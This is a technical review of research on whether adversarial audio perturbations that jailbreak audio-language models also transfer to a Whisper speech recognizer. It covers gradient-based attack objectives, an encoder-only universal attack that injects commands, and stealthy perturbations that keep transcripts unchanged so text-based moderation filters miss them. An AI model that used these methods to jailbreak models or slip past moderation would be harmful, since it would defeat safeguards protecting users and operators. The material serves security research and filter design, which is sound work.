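# Do adversarial perturbations made against audio-language models also affect a separate speech recognizer?

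## The two systems, the perturbation and what transfer would mean

An audio-language model is a language model that takes in sound without first converting it to text. A speech recognizer, or transcriber, only converts speech to text. Companies train audio-language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that bypasses the refusal. Many audio jailbreaks are spoken requests with clever wording or an unusual voice. Others are small changes to the waveform, known as adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes from the model's internals. Many audio-language models process sound with a component that comes from Whisper, a family of recognizers that OpenAI released in 2022. A perturbation made against such a model might therefore also affect a recognizer that processes the same recording.

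In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) added perturbations to recordings of a synthetic voice asking questions like "How's the weather today?" The perturbed recordings got audio-language models to produce harmful answers, but all six people who listened to samples agreed that they sounded like the weather question. A service might also pass the same file to a transcriber. If the transcriber writes "How's the weather today?", the transcript is correct, but whether it protects anyone depends on how the service uses it.

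### From sound to text

Both systems begin by turning the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), Whisper resamples all audio to 16,000 samples per second, then measures the energy in 80 bands (128 in the later large-v3 model) over a 25-millisecond window that moves in 10-millisecond steps. An encoder, a stack of neural-network layers, then converts the grid into a sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Whisper works on 30 seconds at a time, so the encoder produces 1,500 vectors per chunk.

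A second network, the decoder, reads those vectors and writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) puts the two steps in two lines:

$$h = E(A), \qquad p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

Here $A$ is the spectrogram, $E$ the encoder and $h$ the sequence of vectors. The decoder gives a probability $p_i$ to the next token $y_i$, given the tokens it has already written, the vectors, and a short code $c$ that sets the language and the task. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". It can supply words that the sound does not contain, so a mistaken Whisper transcript can be fluent. During early development, Whisper models tended to write plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, and the developers had to use an extra round of training to remove this behavior.

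An audio-language model keeps this front half and puts a different reader behind it. *Voxtral* (2025) names three parts: an audio encoder based on Whisper large-v3, an adapter that shortens the sequence of vectors by a factor of four, and a language model that generates text from the result. Qwen2-Audio, a widely studied open model from Alibaba, has much the same plan. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, started its encoder from the weights of Whisper-large-v3, added a pooling layer so that each vector covers about 40 milliseconds, and attached the language model Qwen-7B. They trained the whole to maximize

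$$P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathrm{Encoder}_\phi(a))$$

where $a$ is the audio, $x_t$ the next text token, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ the trainable weights of the language model and the encoder.

The two formulas are nearly the same. In each, a text generator predicts the next token from earlier text and an encoder's output, and the sound affects the prediction only through the encoder. But Whisper's decoder learned to transcribe speech or translate it into English, whereas Qwen2-Audio's language model also learned to follow spoken instructions. The same encoder output could in principle lead Whisper to transcribe the weather question and Qwen2-Audio to give a harmful answer. Shared encoder weights are therefore a reason to suspect that a perturbation will transfer, but they don't prove that it does.

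Not all audio-language models share those weights, so only some are closely related to a speech recognizer. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) describes Whisper as the typical choice of encoder, but some models use a modified version or a different encoder. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that Audio Flamingo 3 uses an encoder that its developers derived from Whisper-large-v3 and trained further on speech, sound and music. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) states that Alibaba's team dropped Whisper for Qwen3-Omni, the successor to Qwen2-Audio, and trained a new encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio.

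### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Training a neural network relies on a loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one, and on its gradient, which gives the direction in which to nudge each weight so that the loss falls. An attacker who has the model's weights can turn the procedure round. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient now gives the direction in which to nudge each sample of the recording. In general form the attacker looks for

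$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y^{*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the original recording (the carrier), $\delta$ the perturbation, $f$ the model under attack, $y^{*}$ the output that the attacker wants and $\epsilon$ the size limit. For a jailbreak, $y^{*}$ is typically a harmful answer. An attacker who only wants errors does the reverse and maximizes the loss on the correct output $y$. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, call the first kind of attack targeted and the second untargeted, and note that the untargeted kind is much easier, since any gibberish will satisfy it.

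The size limit can take more than one form. A cap on the largest change to any single sample keeps every point of the waveform near its original value. A limit on total energy is usually given as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 40 decibels, the perturbation's overall amplitude is one hundredth of the carrier's. Neither limit measures what a person hears. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) cites listening studies in which the signal-to-noise ratio agreed poorly with human judgment, so "small" in a paper on these attacks means mathematically small unless the perturbation was tested on listeners.

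Even very weak perturbations can do a lot of damage if the attacker chooses them well. Olivier and Raj used Whisper's own gradients to attack it and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. An untargeted perturbation 35 decibels weaker than the speech raised the largest model's error rate from 1.6% to 45.3%. White noise as strong as the speech raised it only to 32.6%. Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise is therefore a poor guide to how it handles perturbations optimized against it.

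In a targeted version of the attack, the same model wrote the researchers' chosen sentence word for word in 82.4% of recordings, from a sample of only 17. The perturbations were also stronger, averaging 26.6 decibels. The paper sets a floor of 30 decibels for counting a success, which seems inconsistent with that average. Attacks aimed at Whisper can therefore make it produce gibberish or a chosen sentence.

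The function $f$ in the objective is the source model, here the audio-language model whose gradients the attacker uses. No term in the objective depends on any other system's output, so any effect on the speech recognizer is a side effect. Dingeto and colleagues assume this access to gradients in their attack, and they leave for future work whether it transfers to systems whose gradients the attacker cannot access.

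### Three possible transcripts and two uses for them

A transcriber that receives the perturbed file may write the carrier's words, in which case the perturbation has not transferred. It may instead write garbled or wrong words that nobody chose, which is untargeted transfer, or the text that the attacker chose, which is targeted transfer. If the attacker optimized for a harmful answer, targeted transfer would be strange, because the transcriber would have to write down a reply that occurs nowhere in the recording as if someone had spoken it. Targeted transfer is easier to imagine when the attacker's chosen output is a spoken command, because transcribers ordinarily write down spoken commands.

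Two uses of transcripts matter here. In replacement, the language model receives only the transcript. In screening, a filter checks the transcript for harmful content, but the audio-language model still receives the audio. The table pairs each design with each possible transcript. Its entries are inferred from how the designs work, not measured.

| The transcriber writes | Replacement | Screening |
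|---|---|---|
| The carrier's words, which are harmless | The text model answers a question about the weather, and the attack fails | The filter has nothing to block, and the attack reaches the audio-language model |
| The carrier's words, which are a harmful request | The text model receives a plain harmful request and can refuse it | The filter receives a plain harmful request and can block it |
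| Garbled words | The text model receives nonsense; the user loses an answer | The filter probably passes the text, unless it treats nonsense as a warning |
| Text the attacker chose | The attack reaches the text model in writing | The filter can block the text if it is harmful on its face |

In the first row, the perturbation does not affect the recognizer, and the correct transcript protects a system that uses replacement but causes a system that uses screening to miss the attack. With replacement, the perturbation stops at the recognizer, and the language model receives only a question about the weather. With screening, the perturbation still reaches the model it was built for, while the filter checks a sentence that no reasonable filter would stop. In the last row, the effects are reversed. Ziv and colleagues observe that when a language model works from a transcript, altering the transcription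 is enough to influence its output. With screening, the same transfer would help, because the attacker's text would appear in the transcript that the filter checks.

Companies have used this kind of screening. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that processes audio and text in the same neural network. A moderation model checks text transcripts of the audio input and output, and blocks the generation if either contains harmful language. Checking the output reduces the problem. If the perturbed audio is transcribed as a weather question, the input check finds nothing, but the moderation model also checks the transcript of the harmful reply. The missed attack in the first row is therefore a failure of the input check. For erotic and violent speech, however, the card's summary of safeguards lists only a check on the transcript of the prompt.

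The transcript can differ from the model's own reading of the audio even without an attack. In the developer reference for its *Realtime* interface, OpenAI explains that its voice models accept audio natively, that a separate recognizer produces the transcript, and that developers should treat the transcript as "a rough guide". Transcription also runs in parallel with the reply and may finish after it, too late for a filter that has to act first. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) describes errors and inconsistencies as common when developers rely on a separate transcription model, and shows how to have the voice model write the transcript itself. That may well improve accuracy, but the filter would then depend on a transcript written by the model under attack. Common errors also complicate the garbled row, because a filter that treats every odd transcript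 as a warning will block many innocent users.

Newer products may check voice differently. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that check inputs and outputs during a conversation and can interrupt it, but does not specify whether the checks use a transcript or the audio itself.

### When the carrier is the harmful request

In the attacks described so far, the carrier is harmless. In others, the carrier is the harmful request itself, spoken aloud, and the perturbation is meant to stop the model from refusing. Dingeto and colleagues contrast their method with AdvWave, an earlier attack of this type. These attacks need a perturbation because spoken harmful requests rarely work on their own. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) played 100 harmful requests to ten open models as ordinary speech, and on average only 7.1%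 of the requests drew a response that a judge model labeled unsafe.

With such a carrier, a faithful transcript is useful in both designs. It omits the perturbation and keeps the plain request, which a text model may refuse and a filter may recognize. Feng and colleagues also placed VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper, in front of the same ten models. The unsafe share for plainly spoken requests fell only from 7.1% to 4.4%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 17.1% to 30.7%. None of the attacks in that test used gradients, so these figures are evidence about how well a filter handles plain requests, not perturbations.

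Garbling is the dangerous outcome for screening because it can hide a request that the filter would otherwise have caught. Olivier and Raj raised a similar concern about platforms that transcribe uploads to find hateful content, where an untargeted perturbation would let a hateful upload go undetected. They also noted that a targeted perturbation could make Whisper transcribe hateful words that nobody spoke, causing the platform to censor a harmless recording.

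Music or noise can also serve as a carrier. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to output a special marker when a segment contains no speech, so a faithful transcript of such a file is empty. An empty transcript leaves a text model or filter with no text to process, much as in the first row of the table.

### What the papers count

Which outcome a paper can show depends on what it measured. Word error rate, the usual measure for recognizers, separates correct transcripts from wrong ones, but a recognizer that writes the attacker's sentence perfectly can score as badly as one that writes gibberish. A high error rate alone therefore shows that the perturbation transferred, but not whether the transfer was targeted. Word error rate also counts harmless formatting differences as errors, as Radford and colleagues warn, so a small rise may mean nothing.

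The abbreviation "ASR" is also ambiguous. Chu and colleagues use it for automatic speech recognition, and Feng and colleagues use it for attack success rate. Ziv and colleagues use both meanings in one sentence, reporting an attack success rate that accepts common speech-recognition spellings of a wake phrase. In work on whether attacks affect recognizers, "ASR results" could refer to the quality of a transcript or the success of an attack, and one can rise as the other falls.

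Writing "success rate" in full removes that ambiguity, but papers also define success differently. Ziv and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model's text output exactly matches the target command, after normalizing case, punctuation and spacing. Dingeto and colleagues have a judge model score how harmful the answer is and count scores above a threshold as successes. A perturbation can therefore succeed under the second definition but fail under the first if it produces a harmful answer that shares almost no words with the attacker's target.

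## Why shared encoder weights matter, and an attack on the encoder alone

Suppose that a service runs an audio-language model beside a Whisper transcriber, and that the two encoders have exactly the same weights. Both systems then turn a recording $x$ into the same sequence of vectors, $h = E(x)$, where $E$ now stands for the spectrogram step and the encoder together. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, the sequence changes by

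$$\Delta h = E(x+\delta) - E(x)$$

A perturbation changes the encoder output $h$ in the same way in both systems, whichever one the attacker targeted. The language model and Whisper's decoder both receive the audio only through $h$, so an attack that works on the language model must change $h$, and Whisper's decoder receives the changed version too.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that the change reaches the decoder, which may still write the same words.

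### One change, two readers

In the large Whisper models each vector holds 1,280 numbers, so $h$ contains nearly two million numbers for every 30 seconds of sound. Many of them carry information that never appears in a transcript. *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that Whisper's encoded audio still contains background noise, and that other researchers have recovered the original speech from it. *Whisper-AuT* describes an earlier project, Whisper-AT, which attached small sound-tagging networks to a Whisper encoder without changing its weights. That project found the non-speech information in the encoder's intermediate layers, so it is less direct evidence about the final output $h$. Still, it shows that a tagger and a transcriber can use the same encoder to extract different information from a recording. A change in $h$ could likewise strongly affect a language model's output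 without changing the transcript.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the language model and Whisper's decoder each respond to movement of $h$ along only one direction, with an angle $\theta$ between the two directions. A perturbation moves $h$ by 3 units along the language model's direction, and the decoder changes a word once $h$ has moved 2 units along its own direction. The perturbation then moves $h$ by $3\cos\theta$ units along the decoder's direction.

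| Angle between the directions | Movement along the decoder's direction | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.6 units | Contains an error |
| 48° | 2.0 units | On the threshold |
| 80° | 0.5 units | Unchanged |

At 80 degrees, the attacker would have to move $h$ by 11.5 units along the language model's direction before the transcript changed. The attacker has no reason to move it that far, since the attack on the language model already works at 3 units.

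The cosine also appears in a formal result. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, study simple networks whose output is a weighted sum of internal numbers. They apply the same internal perturbation to two such networks and divide the harm to the target by the harm to the network under attack:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{attacked}}} = \cos\theta$$

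Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two networks' readout directions. If the directions are unrelated, the average size of $R$ is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, where $H$ is the number of internal dimensions. For $H = 1{,}280$ that gives 0.022, so the 3-unit shift in the illustration would move $h$ by less than 0.1 units along the decoder's direction. $R$ is equally likely to be positive or negative.

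Two models that use the same speech encoder are unlikely to be as unrelated as in the illustration. Both learned to extract words from the same vectors, so a change that makes one word resemble another should affect both. Whisper's decoder also outputs many words per recording, and a single wrong word counts as an error. A real decoder is sensitive to changes in many directions, not just the one in the illustration.

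The encoder itself narrows the possibilities further. An attacker controls the waveform, not $h$, and small changes in sound move $h$ easily in some directions and hardly at all in others. For a small perturbation, $\Delta h \approx J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each number in $h$ changes with each audio sample. Under a limit on total energy, the best perturbation against a reader with direction $w$ is proportional to $J^{\top}w$, which moves $h$ along

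$$\Delta h \propto JJ^{\top}w$$

The directions in which the encoder is easiest to disturb dominate this product, whatever $w$ is. Perturbations made for different readers should therefore disturb $h$ along some of the same lines, though sometimes in opposite directions. This makes garbled transcripts more likely than the calculation for unrelated directions implies, but it is no reason to expect the transcriber to write the attacker's chosen text.

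Researchers can also compare two systems by their gradients at the input, which doesn't require a shared encoder. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) did this for classifiers of handwritten digits and found that perturbations optimized against the source and target models were more alike when the angle between the models' gradients was smaller. According to the paper, the angle is only a relative measure, because transfer also depends on how large the target's gradients are. In the illustration, the 2-unit threshold represents the target's sensitivity, and a more fragile decoder would make errors at wider angles. Neither this paper nor Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of Whisper's decoder and those of a language model, so its size is unknown.

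The closest large experiment used images. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and evaluated more than 40 models that connect an image encoder to a language model. Their optimized images always jailbroke the attacked model but had little or no effect on others, including those with a matching image encoder.

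In one comparison, the researchers started two models from the same image encoder, connector and language model. They trained the first model's connector and language model together, but gave the second model's connector its own training stage first. An image that jailbroke the first model failed on the second. As the paper describes the training, neither recipe changes the image encoder, so the two models presumably had identical encoders and differed only in the later parts. This is strong evidence that sharing an encoder does not guarantee transfer. But the researchers scored how harmful and helpful the answers were, and a harmful answer is much harder to produce by accident than a misspelled word. The result is therefore stronger evidence against targeted transfer than against transfer that only garbles a transcript.

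### Four relations between encoders

If the developers of an audio-language model copy Whisper's encoder and never train it, a perturbation changes the encoder's output by the same $\Delta h$ in both systems, and only the components that read that output differ. By this argument, transfer should be greatest in this case, though the perturbation should garble Whisper's transcript more often than it produces the words the attacker chose.

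The copy has to be exact. Whisper models with "large" in their names have different weights. According to Radford and colleagues, OpenAI trained large-v2 as an additional model, for 2.5 times as many passes over the data as the original. An encoder described as frozen may also differ from Whisper's if it was trained before it was frozen. Alibaba started Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, from Whisper-large-v2's encoder. Chu and colleagues report that they trained this encoder during pre-training while the language model stayed frozen, and then froze the encoder and trained the language model, so the frozen encoder no longer had Whisper's weights.

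Many developers start with Whisper's weights and train them further. *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes an audio-language model whose encoder came from Whisper large-v3. The developers froze the encoder for about the first 20% of pre-training, then trained it with the rest of the model. Such an encoder still resembles Whisper's, but a perturbation that exploits fine details of one set of weights may be less effective on the other. Transfer should therefore decline as training continues, and the attacker should lose control over the exact output before the perturbation stops causing errors.

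Work on images supports the prediction about errors. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that perturbations computed from a pre-trained image encoder alone remained highly effective after the whole encoder was fine-tuned on new data. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) points out that earlier attacks of this type were untargeted. It sets a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose.

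Evidence from text models suggests that more precise control can survive fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 language model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. They attacked some versions with soft prompts, which are sequences of optimized vectors fed directly into the model in place of words. The attacks consistently worked on other versions too, often as well as on the version they were made for. The average cosine similarity between the versions' internal representations was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. But the fine-tuning lasted at most 800 steps. Kimi-Audio's developers trained its encoder for roughly 80% of a run that covered 585 billion audio tokens, so the encoder may have moved much further from Whisper.

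The shared-weights argument does not apply between different sizes of Whisper, because OpenAI trained them as separate models with no weights in common. The tiny model has 4 encoder layers and vectors of 384 numbers, while the large one has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280. A perturbation could still transfer between them without a common $h$, because models that learned from the same recordings may have learned similar responses to sound.

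Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024, *Muting Whisper*) added a 0.64-second sound to the start of recordings and made eight Whisper models return an empty transcript for more than 97% of test samples. They learned a separate sound for each model, so the high success rates at every size show that each model is vulnerable to its own attack, but not that an attack transfers between models.

Alibaba trained Qwen3-Omni's encoder from scratch instead of starting from Whisper's weights. According to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the encoder produces 12.5 vectors per second, compared with Whisper's 50, and each vector draws on a window of one to eight seconds of sound. If shared weights help perturbations transfer, transfer should be weakest between Whisper and an unrelated encoder like this one.

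Two experiments fit that prediction, with caveats. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) used two recognizers of a different type as source models and tested four attack methods on Whisper-small. Whisper's word error rate, about 4% on clean speech, rose by an average of only 0.33 to 0.54 percentage points. But the paper gives explanations that have little to do with weights. Whisper's decoder can use context to fill in a damaged word, and the perturbations covered only three seconds of the 30-second window, which left clean speech on both sides.

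Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SoundBreak*, attacked models that take in sound, video and text. An objective that pushed the audio encoder's output away from its usual direction turned 89.1% of the source model's correct answers on one question set into wrong ones, compared with 10.3% for an objective based on the language model's output. However, the researchers found limited transfer across models and encoders. Success against Whisper large-v2 depended mainly on the strength of the perturbation, with rates above 97% under severe distortion. Severe distortion can ruin almost any transcript, so these errors do not show that the perturbation exploited anything the two systems had in common.

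### Matching the encoder's whole output

Ziv and colleagues removed the language model from the optimization altogether. Their attack, U-TLSA (universal targeted latent-space attack), assumes that the attacker can compute gradients through the encoder but has no access to the language model or its safety measures. The researchers had a synthetic voice speak a command and ran that audio through the encoder, which gave a target sequence of vectors. They then looked for a perturbation that makes the encoder's output for other recordings match the target, frame by frame. The loss is

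$$1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\cos\theta_t$$

where $L$ is the number of frames and $\theta_t$ is the angle, at frame $t$, between the encoder's vector for the perturbed recording and its vector for the spoken command. The loss is zero when every vector points the same way as its counterpart, so the perturbation has to reproduce the whole command in order, not just a few features of it.

The perturbation is also universal, meaning that the same one can be added to any speech to produce a given command. The researchers learned one perturbation per command by minimizing the average loss over many recordings while capping the size of each sample in the perturbation. They used one collection of recordings for learning and tested on 1,000 utterances from each of three others. The target was Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, and they judged success by the exact-match criterion described earlier.

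| Command | Average | One-second keywords | Read audiobooks | Short spoken queries in three English accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlock the door" | 92.6% | 85.5% | 94.5% | 97.7% |
| "I will delete your data" | 91.5% | 93.6% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| "Hey Qwen" | 72.8% | 61.0% | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five draws of random noise with the same size cap never produced a command, so chance or a general disturbance of the model can't explain the results. Ziv and colleagues attribute the wake phrase's low score on keywords partly to the recordings being short. That can't be the whole reason, because the longest command did better on those recordings than on any others.

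Attacking the encoder alone used half the peak memory of optimizing through the full model and completed 3.7 times as many steps per second. The benchmark compared only memory use and speed, so it does not show which approach succeeds more often.

The success criterion also limits what can be concluded from the results. Ziv and colleagues scored what they describe as a "decoded transcription", so the model apparently transcribed the command. A voice assistant that understood "Unlock the door" would normally reply to it or act on it, not repeat it. The results are therefore strong evidence that the attack controls which words the model recognizes, but weaker evidence that it controls what the model does next. None of the three commands tests whether the attack can overcome a refusal.

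### What a standalone Whisper should write

An attack of this kind largely avoids the problem of angles. In the illustration, the perturbation pushed $h$ along the language model's direction, and its effect on Whisper's decoder was incidental. U-TLSA aims to move all of $h$ to the place where a spoken command would put it. If $D$ is Whisper's decoder and $H_{\text{tgt}}$ the encoder's output for the spoken command, then with identical encoder weights

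$$E(x+\delta) \approx H_{\text{tgt}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D\big(E(x+\delta)\big) \approx D(H_{\text{tgt}})$$

The right-hand side is Whisper's transcript of a clear synthetic voice saying "Unlock the door", which should read "Unlock the door". Whisper should therefore output the attacker's command instead of the carrier's words. This would be targeted transfer, even though the attacker didn't use Whisper's decoder to make the perturbation.

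The prediction depends on how close the match is, and success on Qwen2-Audio does not show this. Qwen2-Audio merges neighboring vectors before passing them to its language model, so small mismatches may cancel out there but remain in the input to Whisper's decoder. The loss also ignores the length of each vector, but this probably matters less because Whisper's encoder ends with a normalization step that should keep the lengths within a narrow range.

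Ziv and colleagues did not test the prediction, since they ran neither a separate recognizer nor a second audio-language model. The "transfer" they report is to new recordings on the same model. They call encoder-only attacks a "transferable real-world risk" because many products reuse the same open encoders. That is a reasonable inference, but their experiments do not measure it. A simple test would be to run the perturbed recordings through Whisper-large-v3 and count how often the command appears in the transcript.

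Even a positive result would not necessarily extend to jailbreaks. If an attacker used this method to imitate a spoken harmful request, the language model would receive roughly the same input as if someone had said the request aloud, and could refuse it too. The method can hide a command from human listeners, but it doesn't obviously help the attacker overcome refusals. A perturbation that does so probably has to move $h$ somewhere that ordinary speech does not. The transcript would then depend again on how Whisper's decoder responds to a change designed to affect the language model.

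### Whether Qwen2-Audio still has Whisper's weights

The prediction for U-TLSA depends on the weights being identical, and Ziv and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio as "equipped with" the Whisper-large-v3 encoder. But in the model's report, Chu and colleagues say only that the encoder started from Whisper's weights, and they include its parameters as trainable in the training objective.

The report describes three stages of training: pre-training on many audio tasks, fine-tuning on instructions, and a final stage that used people's judgments of good and bad responses. It does not specify which stages changed the encoder. Alibaba trained only the encoder when pre-training Qwen-Audio. If the team did anything similar for Qwen2-Audio, its encoder weights now differ from Whisper's, perhaps considerably, since the training covered environmental sounds and music as well as speech.

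Qwen2-Audio is therefore most likely one of the models whose weights were trained further. A perturbation that steers its encoder's output to "Unlock the door" would move the output of Whisper-large-v3's encoder only part of the way toward that command, so Whisper could transcribe the command, a garbled sentence or the carrier's own words. Both models are public, so anyone could compare their weights, or feed the same perturbed recording to both encoders and measure how much their outputs differ.

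## What Whisper writes when it hears jailbreak audio

The shared-weights argument gives stronger reason to expect errors in Whisper's transcript than to expect the attacker's own words to appear in it. Two teams checked this directly by running jailbreak audio through Whisper and reading the transcripts. In their tests, the transcript depended mainly on how strong the perturbation was and what sound carried it.

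### How a transcript drifts during an attack

In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) attacked SALMONN-7B, an open audio-language model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance. SALMONN uses a Whisper encoder to extract speech features, while a second network, BEATs, extracts features of other sounds and can label those sounds with tags such as "Snicker" or "Drip". An adapter merges the two sets of features and passes them to the language model Vicuna.

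The researchers started from five short recordings, including a boy's question about mountains and the opening of a song. They optimized each recording to make SALMONN more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about a demographic group, a gender and humanity in general. To test this, they typed harmful requests that the model normally refused and supplied the perturbed audio alongside, so the harmful request was never in the audio. A judge model labeled each answer toxic or not, and the success rate is the share of requests that got a toxic answer. The team ran 178 such experiments and logged Whisper's transcript of the audio during the optimization.

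The transcript changed when the perturbation had no size limit. The table shows how Whisper transcribed the boy's question. The last column gives error rates calculated by comparing the printed transcripts with the eight words of the original.

| Rounds of optimization | Whisper's transcript | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "What is the highest mountain in the world?" | 0% |
| 10 | "What is the hardest mountain in the world?" | 12.5% |
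| 100 | "Food is the hottest mountain in the world." | 25% |
| 250 | "Food is the hate that's mounting in the world." | 50% |
| 500 | "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world." | 50% |
| 1,000 | "Human is the hay that's mounting in the wall." | 62.5% |

Most of the wrong words sound like the ones they replace. "Highest" becomes "hardest", then "hottest", then "hate that's". By the middle of the run, the transcribed sentence also refers to hatred, the theme of the attack, although the boy's question had nothing to do with it.

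The song's transcript changed more. Whisper first transcribed it as "Perfect Love", but after 100 rounds the transcript began "I'm a bigot man!" Many of the other logged transcripts were also in the first person. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the audio gives the language model a hostile persona, which then shapes its answers. They also noticed that the success rate tended to jump when the transcript was particularly unpleasant.

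This result is hard to classify as either targeted or untargeted transfer. The attacker's sentences insult other people, while the printed transcripts mostly describe the speaker, so Whisper was not writing the attacker's chosen text. But random garbling would not repeatedly produce hostile text. Some of the attacker's meaning seems to have reached the transcript without the wording. In terms of the earlier illustration, the language model and Whisper's decoder seem to respond to partly overlapping directions.

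Two control runs showed the same pattern. In the run that started from silence, Whisper wrote "you" throughout and the success rate never passed 10%. The transcript became repetitive and increasingly negative in the run that started from random noise, where the success rate passed 30%.

The connection is loose, though. After 1,000 rounds, Whisper transcribed the song as "I'm thinking about it", written twice. The paper lists 1,000 rounds as its standard setting for the song and gives the unconstrained version a success rate of 40%. If the transcript and the success rate refer to the same file, one of the more effective perturbations produced a transcript that was completely wrong but inoffensive, and a filter for hateful language would have passed it.

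The paper prints only some of the transcripts and does not report how many of the 178 runs produced transcripts that turned hostile. The drift is real, but these examples don't show how often it happens.

### Quiet perturbations that leave the transcript alone

Gupta and colleagues then made the attack harder to notice. In some runs they limited how much each audio sample could change. In others they restricted the frequencies the perturbation could use, or put a short optimized sound before the unaltered recording.

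Whisper's transcripts of these stealthy versions stayed correct throughout optimization, and so did the BEATs tags. The attacks still worked on between 7% and 40% of the harmful requests. For example, the added noise in one version of the song was capped so tightly that, according to the paper, people could not hear it. That version succeeded on 26.7% of requests, and the paper reports that Whisper transcribed it as "Perfect Love", the same as before the attack.

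The weakest stealthy runs in the 7% to 40% range may have achieved nothing, because unoptimized random noise succeeded on 8% of requests. The top of the range is also too low, since a separate table lists the mountain question at 56.7% under the same tight cap. That inaudible perturbation did better than the unconstrained one, which turned the transcript into a sentence about hate and is listed at 33.3%. On average, the stealthy methods succeeded on only 14% to 17.7% of requests.

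The researchers conclude that filtering transcripts "is not a reliable way to detect jailbreak audios". They did not run a filter, but they didn't need to, because a filter that receives only text cannot distinguish two recordings with the same transcript.

The paper does not name the version of Whisper that wrote the transcripts, so it is less clear what the result implies about shared encoders. SALMONN contains only Whisper's encoder, so the researchers also needed a decoder. If they ran a complete Whisper model whose encoder had exactly SALMONN's weights, then in the stealthy runs the encoder's output moved far enough to change the language model's answer but not far enough to change a word of the transcript. If the weights differed, the perturbation may have depended on details of SALMONN's encoder that the transcriber lacked.

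A perturbation could also influence the language model through BEATs while barely changing the Whisper encoder's output. The unchanged tags don't rule this out, because a few tags summarize BEATs's output as coarsely as a transcript summarizes Whisper's. The same experiment would be much easier to interpret on a model whose only audio encoder came from Whisper.

### The carrier determines how harmful the transcript looks

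The second test used a known transcriber, Whisper-large-v3. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used it to transcribe their perturbed recordings, then scored the text for toxicity from 0 to 1 with OpenAI's moderation tool. They had attacked eight audio-language models, including SALMONN, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio. Whisper-large-v3's encoder is closely related to Qwen2-Audio's and more distantly related to Qwen-Audio's, but the paper does not identify the encoder versions of the attacked models.

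The study considers two attackers. One controls the whole recording and wants the model to give a harmful answer. The other can only play a sound after someone else finishes speaking, and wants the model to give a fixed reply, which in the main test was a rude refusal.

The table covers attacks in which the attacker controls the recording. The success rates are the share of attempts in which a classifier judged that Qwen2-Audio had carried out the harmful request. The last column comes from 30 people who listened to a sample of recordings and chose among four descriptions.

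| Carrier | Toxicity score of the transcript | Success rate on Qwen2-Audio | Listeners' most common judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken harmful request | Above 0.7 | 83.6% | Harmful instruction (83%) |
| Harmless speech | Near 0 | 67.5% | Harmless instruction (73%) |
| Sound effects | Near 0 | 94.4% | No instruction (90%, with music) |
| Music | Near 0 | 88.2% | No instruction (90%, with sound effects) |

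When the carrier audio was a harmful request, the perturbation got past the model's refusals, but the request still showed up in Whisper's transcript. Chen and colleagues scored three earlier attacks in the same way. Two of them, SpeechGuard and one the paper calls Abusing, also add gradient-based perturbations, and their transcripts scored 0.75 and 0.61. The third, VoiceJailbreak, uses spoken fictional stories without a perturbation and scored 0.78. If the perturbations had badly garbled the requests, SpeechGuard and Abusing should have scored much lower than VoiceJailbreak. Only Abusing's score is low enough to make such garbling plausible. These scores are averages, so a filter could still have passed some individual recordings.

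*AdvWave* (2024) should behave similarly, though this is inferred from its design rather than measured. According to Chen and colleagues, it appends optimized audio to a spoken harmful request and shapes that audio to resemble environmental sound, but a listener can still notice the request. A speech recognizer that handles the audio as well as a listener does would transcribe the request.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, tested eight jailbreak attacks on twelve models and found AdvWave the strongest, with a 96.2% success rate. But their main tests used a version of AdvWave in which GPT-4o rewrites the wording of the request, which needs no access to the attacked model's gradients. The result is therefore weak evidence about waveform perturbations, and an accurate transcript of the resulting speech would contain the rewritten request.

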